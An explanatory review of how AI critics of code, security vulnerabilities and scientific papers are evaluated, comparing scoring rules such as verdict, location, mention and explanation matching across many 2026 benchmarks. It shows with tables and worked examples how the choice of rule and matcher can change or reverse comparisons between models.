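Suppose the reference comment for the averaging function is "the divisor should be `len(xs)`". A critic that writes "the divisor should be `total`" is wrong, but its comment has more word overlap with the reference than "dividing by one less than the count makes the mean too large", which correctly identifies the bug.

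*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several automatic measures against human judgment. Its benchmark, MCR-Bench, has 2,269 tasks from pull requests that went through several rounds of review. Four senior developers checked which known defects a 10% sample of the AI comments had hit. The table shows how well each measure agrees with the hit rates from this human check, using a form of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily. As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

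| Automatic measure | Agreement with human hit rates |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (shared word sequences) | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 (shared runs of up to four words) | 0.27 |
| A model rates the comment's overall quality | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| A model decides whether the comment hits a known defect | 0.67 to 0.73 |

The ranges cover three judge models. Each model's judgments matched people's more closely on the narrow question about a known defect than on general quality. The choice of question affected agreement more than the choice of judge, but even the best figure, 0.73, allows for errors in individual cases.

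Even with a good judge, detection rates from different benchmarks are not comparable. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a recall of 30.6% on SWE-PRBench, 29.3% in the five-model comparison and 63.0% on MCR-Bench. The definition of a hit alone can't explain the difference. On MCR-Bench, the critic sees the earlier discussion of the pull request, and the answer key includes defects that reviewers have already raised but that remain open. A critic can therefore get credit for some defects by reading other reviewers' comments, which it can't do on SWE-PRBench.

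### Per pull request or per bug

When a pull request contains several known bugs, the evaluator also has to decide what to measure, such as the share of all bugs that the critic finds or the share of pull requests in which it finds at least one. These two shares are equal for CR-Bench, which has one known bug per pull request, but they can differ widely on other benchmarks.

Augment, and later Zhang and colleagues, revised the answer key for Greptile's 50 pull requests. It now lists 136 issues, an average of 2.7 per pull request. A critic that found exactly one issue in every pull request would score 100% if hits were counted by pull request and 37% if they were counted by issue.

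Kumar and colleagues tested Haiku and Sonnet on this version. Haiku found 56 of the issues (41.2%) and Sonnet found 30 (22.1%). Sonnet found something in 60% of the pull requests if each of its hits was in a different one, but the figure could be much lower if the hits were concentrated in a few. The published totals don't show how the hits were distributed.

Zhang and colleagues ran a simple review agent on the same set with three combinations of models. Each version found 48 issues, for a recall of 35%, but the number of hits differed between versions on 34 of the 50 pull requests. The versions could therefore have the same score per bug but different scores per pull request.

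A third method calculates recall separately for each pull request and averages the results, as Zhang and colleagues do with their live data. Suppose one pull request has nine bugs and another has one. A critic that finds all nine but misses the single bug has found 90% of the bugs, but its average recall is 50%. A critic that finds one bug in each has found only 20% of the bugs, but its average recall is 56%, and it has found something in both pull requests. The first critic scores higher only on the share of all bugs found.

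Averaging by pull request may also overstate how well tools do on large changes. In the live data, recall fell from 59.9% on pull requests of up to 50 lines to 26.0% on those of at least 1,000 lines. If larger pull requests also contain more problems, tools find a smaller share of all problems than the average suggests.

The best measure depends on what happens after the review. If any valid warning leads a person to inspect the whole pull request, the share of pull requests with at least one hit is the most relevant. If the developer fixes only what the critic lists and then merges the code, every missed bug stays in the program, so the share of all bugs found matters more.

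## Security vulnerabilities: correct verdicts with the wrong cause

A security vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, for example to read data they shouldn't see. In most tests of whether models can detect one, the evaluator shows the model a function with a known vulnerability and, separately, the patched version, and asks each time whether the code is vulnerable. The evaluator doesn't ask for review comments and scores only the yes or no, so this is a verdict rule.

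A model can correctly call code vulnerable but blame a flaw that isn't there. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, give the example of a short C function that removes an entry from a cache. The function frees the entry's memory and then reads the entry's name to log it, which is a use-after-free bug. A model called the function vulnerable and named the right type of bug, but an old comment misled it into blaming an earlier call that frees nothing. A developer who acted on that explanation could change harmless lines and leave the bug in place.

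Hu and colleagues also asked four models about 64 functions with use-after-free bugs and their patched versions. The first column below is calculated from the accuracy and false alarm rates they report.

| Model | Vulnerable versions flagged | Patched versions flagged | Right type of bug named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | about 69% | 49% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 26B | about 66% | 74% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 64% | 46% | 13% |
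| GPT-5.6 sol | about 56% | 38% | 13% |

Gemma ranks second at flagging vulnerable code but last at naming the type of bug. It flagged patched code even more often than vulnerable code, so its detection rate is little evidence that it can recognize vulnerabilities. The other three models differ by at most two functions in how often they named the right type. Naming the type is still a looser standard than explaining the cause, because the answer about the cache would pass despite getting the cause wrong.

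### Scoring the verdict and the cause together

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Vulnerability Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, score both the verdict and the explanation. They describe each answer by a triple (G, P, R), where G is the ground truth (vulnerable or patched), P is the model's prediction, and R is whether its explanation matches a reference account of the cause. GPT-5 wrote most of the reference accounts from vulnerability reports, developers' discussions and the patches, and also judged whether the explanations matched them. To match, an explanation must be consistent in meaning with the reference, so a model gets no credit for describing a different bug in the same function.

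| Code | Prediction | Explanation | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Match | True positive |
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Mismatch | False negative |
| Vulnerable | Safe | Not scored | False negative |
| Patched | Safe | Not scored | True negative |
| Patched | Vulnerable | Mismatch | False positive |
| Patched | Vulnerable | Match | True negative |

A correct verdict of "vulnerable" with the wrong cause therefore counts the same as a missed vulnerability. The scheme is more lenient on patched code. In the last row, a "match" means the model either identified the fix or flagged something other than the repaired vulnerability. Lu and colleagues reason that the model may have found another real issue, but a model that reports a nonexistent flaw could also avoid being marked as a false positive this way.

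Reasoning precision, recall and F1 use these categories in the usual formulas. Suppose a model sees 100 vulnerable and 100 patched functions. It flags 80 of the vulnerable ones, 50 of them for the right cause, and 40 of the patched ones, 10 of which fall in the last row. Its ordinary F1 is

2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 40 + 20) = 72.7%

and its reasoning F1 is

2 × 50 / (2 × 50 + 30 + 50) = 55.6%

In the current version of the paper, 725 of 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%) had the wrong cause. The share was 36.4% in the first version. When people checked 400 of GPT-5's matching decisions, they found errors in 9.0% of the mismatches and 1.5% of the matches. Correcting for those rates would lower the 30.3% by only about two percentage points.

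The leading models, such as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an ordinary F1 of about 60% to 65%, but a reasoning F1 between about 29% and 50%. Models that were nearly tied on verdicts were up to 20 points apart when the cause also had to match. Lu and colleagues chart the individual scores but don't list them, so the spread is easier to establish than exact changes of rank. The clearest drop is for Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged over 80% of the vulnerable code but had a reasoning F1 below 10%.

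Even the verdict scores were weak. None of the leading models beat the 66.7% they would get on a balanced test by always answering "vulnerable". These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer systems probably do better. In an exploratory test, apparently on simpler code, the agents Claude Code and Codex, which could look up the rest of the program, reached reasoning F1 scores of 78.5% and 81.4%.

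The share of detections with a correct cause can also mislead on its own. *DREA* (2026) found wrong reasons behind 26% to 55% of correct detections. With DeepSeek-V3.2, its whole-repository search explained 45% of its detections correctly, compared with 74% for a method that read one function at a time. But the repository search also detected many more vulnerabilities, including harder ones. For example, a method that correctly explained 74% of 30 detections would explain about 22 vulnerabilities, while one that correctly explained 45% of 60 would explain 27. Reasoning recall avoids penalizing the second method for its extra detections because it divides by all the vulnerabilities in the test.

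### Blocking a change and naming its flaw

In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same distinction to pull requests. They ask whether a reviewer blocks a vulnerable change, whether it identifies the vulnerability, and whether it supports the diagnosis with the right code. They compare CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, with PRGuard, their own system, running on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

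On 31 vulnerable changes, the ranking of the two tools depends on whether they are scored on blocking the change or identifying the vulnerability. CodeRabbit blocked 24 changes and PRGuard 22, but PRGuard identified 22 of the vulnerabilities and CodeRabbit only 16. However, PRGuard had discovered 12 of the 31 vulnerabilities in earlier runs with GPT-5.5. The published totals let us separate those 12 cases from the other 19.

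| Cases | Tool | Blocked | Identified | Blocked, identified and supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 discovered by PRGuard | PRGuard | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 discovered by PRGuard | CodeRabbit | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 19 others | PRGuard | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| 19 others | CodeRabbit | 14 | 12 | 12 |

The reversal comes entirely from the 12 cases that PRGuard had discovered. On the other 19, the tools tie on identification and CodeRabbit leads on the strictest measure. Chen and colleagues treat PRGuard's results with GPT-5.5 on the 12 cases as biased, but the DeepSeek version uses the same procedure and probably benefits too. The 12 cases are still good evidence that a tool can block a change without identifying its vulnerability, since CodeRabbit blocked ten of the changes and identified the vulnerability in only four.

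### Checking the reasoning without an answer key

Hu and colleagues built VERA, a system that audits a model's reasoning against the code instead of against a reference explanation. The model fills in a structured record instead of prose. It lists the relevant variables and operations, traces how each piece of memory changes state (from "allocated" to "freed", for example), states which safety rule the code breaks, and gives a verdict. VERA then runs eight checks, most of them with ordinary programs. In the cache example, the model would have to record that the earlier call frees the entry, and VERA would find no such operation in the code.

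Hu and colleagues ran VERA on records from six models. These are the failure rates for five of the six checks that rely mainly on programs. The sixth, for unreachable code, almost never failed.

| What the record must do | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| List the relevant variables and operations | 51% | 48% |
| Refer only to execution paths it has declared | 23% | 22% |
| Trace every listed operation on a tracked variable | 31% | 31% |
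| Give the right state changes in the right order | 39% | 39% |
| Reach a verdict that follows from the trace | 64% | 59% |

At least 64% of the records with correct verdicts therefore failed some check. According to the paper's abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts in a manual review of ordinary prose explanations came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The table for that review doesn't support such a high share for most of the models. Sonnet 5 cited outside facts in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong, but GPT-5.5 cited outside facts in only 2% and made unverifiable claims in 19%.

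The best-known result is that model judges missed 87% of the flaws that VERA detected. This figure seems to count individual flaws. If a judge gets credit for noticing any error in an answer that VERA flagged, the paper's agreement figures imply that the three judges missed at most 59%, 66% and 78% of those answers. The judges also had an open-ended task. When Hu and colleagues gave them VERA's eight categories to check, the judges objected to far more answers, and at least one judge flagged too much on almost every check.

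Another problem with the comparison is that the judges and VERA may have read different texts. According to the experiment's description, the judges read prose explanations while VERA read structured records, but in one example a judge rates the same record as VERA. If the texts differed, some of the "missed" flaws may not have been in what the judges read.

### Does every flaw spoil the report?

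Some of VERA's checks catch mistakes that would mislead a developer, such as a claim that a call frees memory when it doesn't. Others can fail a record for a clerical error, such as referring to a path by an undeclared number or leaving out a variable unrelated to the vulnerability. A developer could still find and fix the right bug from a record with either of these clerical errors.

VERA separates minor from major errors by how a check fails. A claim that the visible code can't confirm produces a warning, while a definite conflict with the code or within the record counts as major. Neither category measures whether the report would lead to the right fix. A record could also pass every check but miss a vulnerability outside the kinds VERA covers, if it accurately described a harmless sequence of operations and concluded that the code is safe.

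The nearly equal failure rates for correct and incorrect verdicts have two possible explanations. Hu and colleagues conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. But many of the flaws may have little effect on the conclusion, which would make them equally common in both groups. People could test this by reading a sample of the flagged records and judging whether each flaw changes the stated cause. VERA's validation can't distinguish the two explanations because it used deliberately inserted errors and excluded those already in the records.

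### Any finding or the first finding

Agents that review whole changes often report several possible vulnerabilities. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested eight current models on 265 changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The agents could read the whole repository but received no description of the flaw. A finding earned credit only if it explained the root cause.

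Yang and colleagues report how often any finding did this and how often the first one did, which they call Hit@1. Hit@1 is a range because the judge's reply didn't always show which finding the judge had credited. The first column below also counts cases where an agent only pointed to a file containing the flaw.

| Agent | Right cause or at least right file | Right cause in any finding | Right cause in first finding | Findings per change |
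|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 95.5% | 78.1% | 46.4–55.5% | 3.1 |
| GPT-6 sol | 90.9% | 76.2% | 44.9–57.0% | 3.1 |
| GLM 5.3 | 98.1% | 74.7% | 49.8–58.1% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.8% | 74.0% | 47.2–55.1% | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.2% | 59.2% | 41.1–47.9% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 79.6% | 55.8% | 43.8–46.4% | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 luna | 80.4% | 55.5% | 42.6–46.4% | 1.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 74.0% | 32.5% | 20.4–26.8% | 2.2 |

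Grok 4.6 leads GPT-5.6 sol by 22 points if any finding counts. If only the first finding counts, the lead is at most 12 points and may be zero. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 sol are almost level in the first column but 17 points apart on identifying the cause. Giving credit for the right file would also reward complaints about code that no longer has the flaw. When agents reviewed versions of the changes that included the later repair, 74.9% of their reviews still had a finding in a relevant file.

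Longer reports help mainly when someone reads all of them. On the 260 changes it completed, Anthropic's security review system, running Opus 5.5, raised the share of flaws found from 73.8% to 81.5%. Findings per change also rose, from 2.5 to 8.4. That is about 77 extra findings for each extra flaw found, though some of them may be real flaws outside the answer key. The upper limit on Hit@1, which counts only the first finding, stayed at 54.6%, so a developer who read only that finding would probably have gained little.

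Hit@1 may understate what the agents could do if they tried to rank their findings. According to the published summary of their instructions, they were asked for every plausible failure, with no mention of putting the most likely first. Even so, when a report had several findings and the judge identified the correct one, the correct finding came first 59% of the time, compared with 33% for a random order.

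Claude Opus 5.5 was the judge, and it agreed with a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 96.9% of the 2,143 reports that contained findings. The 67 disagreements split almost evenly, so switching judges would barely change the overall detection rate. Both models come from Anthropic and could share mistakes, so their agreement does not measure accuracy.

### When a yes-or-no alarm is enough

The explanation matters much less if every alarm leads to a full human review. Chen and colleagues describe a change that failed to check which project a user was allowed to access. An AI reviewer blocked it because of an unrelated problem with the display of secrets. If a security engineer then examined the whole change and found the missing check, the alarm would still have been useful. The verdict rule measures the right thing for a team that works this way, provided it also counts false alarms.

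The value of a correct verdict with the wrong cause depends on the engineer finding the flaw. All 265 changes in the study by Yang and colleagues entered their projects before anyone reported the vulnerability, so any review they received had not stopped them. An alarm would make reviewers look harder, but a convincing wrong explanation could also lead them to look in the wrong place.

Full reviews also take a lot of time when there are many alarms. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month, 10 of them vulnerable, and a full security review takes two hours. A critic that flags nine of the vulnerable changes and 5% of the others produces about 59 alarms. Reviewing them takes 118 hours, or 13 hours for each vulnerable change flagged. If the critic flags 49% of the other changes, as GPT-5.5 did with patched functions, it produces about 494 alarms, and reviewing them takes 110 hours for each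 vulnerable change flagged. Ordinary changes probably cause fewer false alarms than patched functions, which closely resemble vulnerable code.

The volume of code is growing quickly. Chen and colleagues cite GitHub figures showing that developers were merging almost 130 million pull requests a month by August 2026. If a critic flagged just 1% of them and each took two hours to review, the reviews would take about 2.6 million hours a month.

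A company could save time by checking only the cause the critic gives. At ten minutes each, the 494 alarms would take 82 hours instead of 988. But if the critic gave the right cause for only five of the nine vulnerable changes it flagged, the company could dismiss the other four as false alarms and catch only five of the ten vulnerabilities. The critic's detection rate under the verdict rule would still be 90%.

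## Errors planted in scientific papers

Medical editors planted errors in manuscripts to test human reviewers long before AI critics existed. Recent tests of AI reviewers use much the same method, but what counts as a detection varies widely between them.

### What human reviewers found

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the medical journal *BMJ* had accepted, then sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on about two of the eight weaknesses on average.

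Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a larger trial, reported in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008). They sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers reported an average of 2.6 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference to how many they reported.

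Both trials used a mention rule. The second also shows that recommending rejection is different from detecting a particular error. Its reviewers most often found biased randomization, a fault in how patients were assigned to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection named this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Many reviewers therefore recommended rejection without naming it, though they may have found other sufficient reasons.

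A reviewer who reports few errors may have noticed more. Someone who has found one fatal flaw may see no point in listing eight others.

### Credit for marking the right passage

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses a location rule. GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted errors into recent machine-learning papers, each meant to invalidate one of the paper's main claims, which produced 713 flawed papers. A critic reads the PDF and returns up to ten excerpts, most serious first. No excerpt may be longer than the longest passage the answer key lists for the error, which stops a critic from quoting the whole paper.

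A program compares each excerpt with each passage in the key. If d is the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and m is the number of words in the longer text, then

similarity = 1 − d/m

Suppose the key contains "Our method reaches a 2.5 times speed-up over the strongest baseline on average", and the critic quotes only "reaches a 2.5 times speed-up over the strongest baseline". The quote leaves out four of the 13 words, so the similarity is 1 − 4/13 = 0.69. Any similarity above 0.5 earns credit. If the program finds no match, the critic can still earn credit if a model judges that one of the critic's excerpts corresponds to the error.

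The last column below is calculated from the published rates and the average number of excerpts.

| Critic | First excerpt | First three | Up to ten | Average excerpts | Errors found per 100 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 8.5 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5.4 | 4.0 |
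| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 3.8 | 5.2 |

DeepSeek trails Grok when only the first excerpt counts, ties with it when the first three count, and leads by 12 points when all ten count. Much of that lead comes from listing more excerpts. Gemini ranks last when all ten count but finds the most errors per excerpt. It might not keep that rate if it had to list ten, because later excerpts are usually weaker guesses.

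The scores are low partly because Xi and colleagues filtered out easy errors, including any that the inserting model could find in a fresh attempt. Only 7% of GPT 5's errors and 39% of Gemini's remained. GPT 5 then located 30.9% of its own remaining errors in the main test. Chance may have helped, as may reading a PDF instead of the source file, but the scoring was also looser because the filter used only the similarity measure, whereas the main test also accepted the judge's opinion.

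### Adding the reason

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) gives an example of a planted error that a critic could flag for the wrong reason. A paper's abstract and results both report a 2.25-fold speed-up, and the edit changes the figure in the abstract to 2.5. A critic that quotes the altered sentence but complains about a weak baseline has missed the contradiction, yet it would pass the test in *FLAWS*.

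Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, would reject that complaint. In their test, the passage that a comment quotes must first approximately contain the altered text. A model then rates from 1 to 5 how well the comment's explanation identifies the planted error, and a rating of 3 or more passes. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, a partly correct explanation can probably earn credit.

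The location stage can also reject a correct explanation. Suppose a critic quotes the results table and writes that its 2.25 contradicts the abstract's 2.5. The critic has found the planted error, but its quote doesn't contain the altered sentence. *FLAWS* is more likely to accept such an answer because its answer key also includes unaltered passages that bear on the error. A contradiction always involves at least two passages, so a location rule has to allow for critics that quote an unaltered one.

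Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics, and ran the strongest models on 24 of the papers. The best system was OpenAIReview, an open-source tool from the University of Chicago, where most of the team works. It reads a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary. With GPT-5.5, it found 71.6% of the errors, while GPT-5.5 with a single prompt found 59.8%. OpenAIReview found 85.2% of the errors in experimental design or analysis but only 47.3% of the small changes to formulas and numbers.

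Unlike *FLAWS*, this benchmark does not limit the number of comments. On a separate set of papers, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 wrote 19 comments per paper, while the commercial system Reviewer3 wrote about seven. Reviewer3 found 26.5% of the planted errors. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it is meant to pick out the most important problems, so recall may understate its value. They did not measure precision on the planted-error test.

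Some of the planted errors may not have been errors. Nguyen and colleagues manually checked 40 and judged 33 valid, two invalid and five ambiguous. A critic would lose a point for sensibly ignoring an invalid edit and could gain one for objecting to it. Six models together found 83.3% of the planted errors, close to the share judged valid in this small check, so some of the misses may not be failures.

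### The problem that the authors admitted

Using natural errors avoids the question of whether an edit made a paper wrong, but the answer key is harder to control. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, used papers that their authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv because of a serious error, with the withdrawal notices as the answer key. After removing papers whose notices were too vague, they had 1,225 papers and tested critics on 245, about half of them in mathematics.

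Each critic could report up to five problems. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, decided whether any reported problem was "exactly the same problem" as the one in the notice. The judges had to answer "No" unless they were certain, and a critic earned credit only if both answered yes. As a critic, o3 found the problem in 48.2% of papers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found it in 39.2%.

The judges differed in strictness despite the strict wording. On the same o3 outputs, the Gemini judge alone would have given a score of 80.4%, and the o3 judge alone 50.2%. In one case, a critic reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation, while the notice mentioned an error in equation 13. The Gemini judge called it "extremely likely" that these were the same equation. Requiring two votes guards against such guesses, but it also lets one overcautious judge block a correct match.

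When a notice names only equation 13, a grader can't tell whether the critic found the right fault in it. For such papers, "exactly the same problem" means little more than the same location. The rule can also fail to credit good criticism, because a withdrawn paper may contain serious errors that its authors never noticed or didn't mention.

### A mention in an ordinary review

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) asked for full reviews instead of lists of errors. Its agent, also called ProReviewer, is built on a small model with 8 billion parameters. The agent keeps a log of claims, questions and notes as it reads a paper, and it must cite log entries for every strength or weakness in its final review.

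The test used 115 papers, each in three flawed versions. One version exaggerated a finding, another changed a result to contradict the conclusion, and the third changed the conclusion so it no longer fit the result. GPT-5.4 nano judged whether any weakness listed in each review identified the planted error, and a detection counted only if it reported high confidence. ProReviewer detected 27% of the errors, while the best competing system, running on a model with 397 billion parameters, detected 21%.

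The judge sometimes credited generic remarks related to the error. For example, it could count a request to discuss how well a method generalizes as noticing that the experiments didn't support a claim about several domains. In a human check of 50 decisions, 88% of the detections it credited were correct. At that rate, about 24 of ProReviewer's 27 points would stand, before adding any detections the judge missed. A critic could also lose credit by raising the error as a question to the authors, because the judge saw only the weaknesses the critic listed.

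Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. They made three flawed copies of each paper with four errors apiece (three apiece for one paper with too few equations). The errors covered general problems, mathematics, numbers and citations, and ranged from subtle to blatant. The team counted an error as caught if it was identified anywhere in the review. Three models from different companies voted on whether each error had been caught, and in uncertain cases one of the three judged it again with the full paper.

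Twelve systems took part, including the team's own, Skepthical, which checks calculations with software and retrieves cited papers. These are the results for Skepthical and for GPT-5.5 with three different prompts. The false-flag figure is the share of a system's complaints about the unaltered papers that the evaluators judged clearly wrong.

| System | Errors found, astrophysics | False flags, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False flags, machine learning |
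|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, short checklist | 68.9% | 17.1% | 76.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5, full instructions | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |

On astrophysics papers, the short checklist led to more errors being found than the full instructions did, but also to five times the rate of false flags. Skepthical leads GPT-5.5 by 9.3 points when GPT-5.5 is given the full instructions, but by only 1.7 points when it is given the checklist, a difference well within sampling error.

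The false-flag figures are less reliable than the detection rates. They measure the share of complaints that were wrong, not the share of sound papers that a system criticized. The unaltered papers may also contain real flaws, and the judges agreed much less often about these complaints than about the planted errors.

When Zubeldia and colleagues removed the Google judge and required the other two to agree, Skepthical's score on astrophysics fell to 63.3%, and its lead over GPT-5.5 with full instructions shrank from 9.3 points to 2.6. The order of the top three systems stayed the same. The researchers did not compare their rule with a location or explanation rule.

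One team member also scored the reviews of a single astrophysics paper without seeing the panel's decisions. The team member and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions, and in the other five the panel gave credit that the team member did not. The detection rate was 34.8% under the panel's scoring and 31.1% under the team member's. The team member therefore rejected about 11% of the panel's credits, compared with 12% in the ProReviewer check and 9% in a similar check of *FLAWS*. These checks are small, but they all suggest that automatic scoring slightly overstates detection.

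### Errors noticed but not reported

ProReviewer's log shows whether the agent noticed an error that its review left out. Fang and colleagues examined 50 missed errors of each type. In 44% of the missed conclusion errors, the agent recorded the inconsistency in its log but didn't mention it in the final review. In one case, it logged a claim as weak because the conclusion overstated the results, but in the review it criticized only missing baselines and limited ablations (tests that remove parts of a system).

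ProReviewer reported 27% of the conclusion errors. If the sample is representative, its log contained another 32% (0.44 × the 73% it missed), so scoring the log and the review together would raise detection to about 59%. With only 50 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 69%. Even the low end is far above the published score, and the agent could reach it without reading more carefully.

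In about half of the sampled cases with an altered result, the agent missed the error because it hadn't checked the altered value against the relevant table or figure. For example, it would accept that a method beat its baseline without noticing that the table now contradicted the claim. Scoring the log would not help with these errors, because the agent never found them.

However, the 59% is not a fair replacement for the 27%, because a log gives the agent many more chances to mention an error. In one published example, the log had 50 entries, while the final review listed five weaknesses. Some entries also record passing doubts that the agent later resolves. Fang and colleagues found that 87.2% of the log entries they checked were faithful to the paper, but they checked only entries cited in the final reviews. Uncited entries could be less reliable.

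Which text to score depends on what the critic's users will read. If an editor receives only the review, 27% is the right figure, because an error that appears only in the log doesn't help the editor. If a developer wants to know why the agent fails, both figures are useful, because an agent that never notices an error needs to check papers better, while one that notices it but leaves it out of the review needs to choose better what to report.

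ProReviewer delivers its log along with the review, so a diligent reader could find the errors missing from the review there, but its test gives no credit for them. Skepthical also attaches full reports on mathematics, numbers and citations to its reviews, and the audit does count errors found in those reports. An evaluator who scores such material should also count its false claims and the time it takes to read.

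For human reviewers, only the final report is available. Some of the *BMJ* reviewers may have noticed errors that they left out of their reports, so their scores could understate how many they noticed.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

Some models took more than one of these tests, and their scores do not fall as the scoring rules get stricter.

| Model | Test | What earned credit | Errors found |
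|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | *FLAWS* | Right passage | 19.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Zhang and Abernethy | Exact problem, two judges | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Nguyen and colleagues, single prompt | Right passage and explanation | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Zubeldia and colleagues, one-sentence prompt | Error identified anywhere | 60.5% and 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Nguyen and colleagues, single prompt | Right passage and explanation | 54.3% |
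| Claude Opus 4.7 | Zubeldia and colleagues, one-sentence prompt | Error identified anywhere | 36.7% and 43.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored twice as high when it had to name the exact problem as when it only had to mark the passage, probably because the errors it had to name were easier to find, since *FLAWS* kept only errors that survived its filters. The audit's subtle errors, by contrast, include typos such as "affect" for "effect". Missing one of these lowers a critic's score as much as missing a contradiction between the abstract and the results.

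The instructions given to a critic also affect how many errors it finds. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts and gave credit only if a review correctly identified an error's location and nature. Two older open-weight models found 12.1% of the errors when they wrote ordinary reviews and 22.2% when the prompt told them to cross-check claims, numbers and figures. In the audit, replacing the one-sentence prompt with full instructions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 11.1% to 51.1% on machine-learning papers. Both studies used the same scoring rule for both prompts. *FLAWS* asked critics to look for errors, while ProReviewer's test asked for a general review, so part of the gap between 39% and 27% could come from this difference in instructions.

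Comparisons between models can also change. GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.7 by less than six points in Nguyen and colleagues' test, but by 20 to 24 points in the audit with the one-sentence prompt. The scoring rule may have contributed to this difference, but so may the prompts, the papers and the types of error.

For the same reasons, the *BMJ* reviewers' score of about 30% can't be compared with the 70% that the best AI systems achieve. The reviewers read different papers with different errors and had no checklist. A fair comparison would require giving people and AI systems the same flawed papers and instructions, then scoring both sets of reviews under each rule. For AI critics alone, Zhang and Abernethy have published their critics' full outputs, so someone could rescore those under a looser or stricter rule without running the critics again.

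## How the matching step can change or reverse a comparison

Rescoring saved critiques requires a matcher, and two matchers can rank critics differently based on the same critiques. A matcher can miss a finding that identifies the reference flaw or credit one that doesn't. If each mistake is equally common across critics, the scores will be off but the ranking will usually stay the same. Four studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that the mistakes are equally common across critics.

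### Credit for quoting most of the text

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested whether a critic finds more errors when it can read the source material. (This paper is separate from the two code review studies whose first authors are also named Kumar.) They used answers that models had written from retrieved passages, and annotators had marked the errors in those answers. In one example, the answer said that the passages did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. One passage did give a price per square foot, but a critic that saw only the answer could not know that.

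Gemini 2.5 Flash criticized 400 flawed answers, once with the passages and once without. The answers contained 562 marked errors. Two matchers scored the same critiques. The "generous" matcher, a small language model, decided whether a complaint identified the error. The "strict" matcher, a program, gave credit if the text quoted in a complaint overlapped the marked words.

| Matcher | Errors found without the source | Errors found with the source |
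|---|---|---|
| Language model ("generous") | 65% | 91% |
| Quote overlap ("strict") | 95% | 92% |

When a language model did the matching, the critic was credited with finding 40% more errors with the source than without it. With the quote matcher, the critic did slightly better without the source, though chance could explain that difference. The "strict" matcher gave more credit, so the labels are misleading, as they were for the strict and lenient prompts in *CR-Bench-v2*.

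The quote matcher's result probably comes from critics quoting much of each answer. A critic that can't check the facts may object to almost everything. In a related test on answers without errors, three critics flagged 73% to 80% of the text when they lacked the source and 25% to 57% when they had it. A critic that quotes eight of an answer's ten sentences at random will quote the faulty one 80% of the time. If the error spans two sentences, it will quote at least one of them 98% of the time. Kumar and colleagues also pooled the complaints from three runs, which gave the critic more chances to quote the right words.

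The two matchers agreed on 94% of the errors when the critic had the source, but on only 70% when it didn't. Without the source, their scores differed by 30 points, so nearly all the disagreements must have been errors that the quote matcher counted as caught and the language model didn't.

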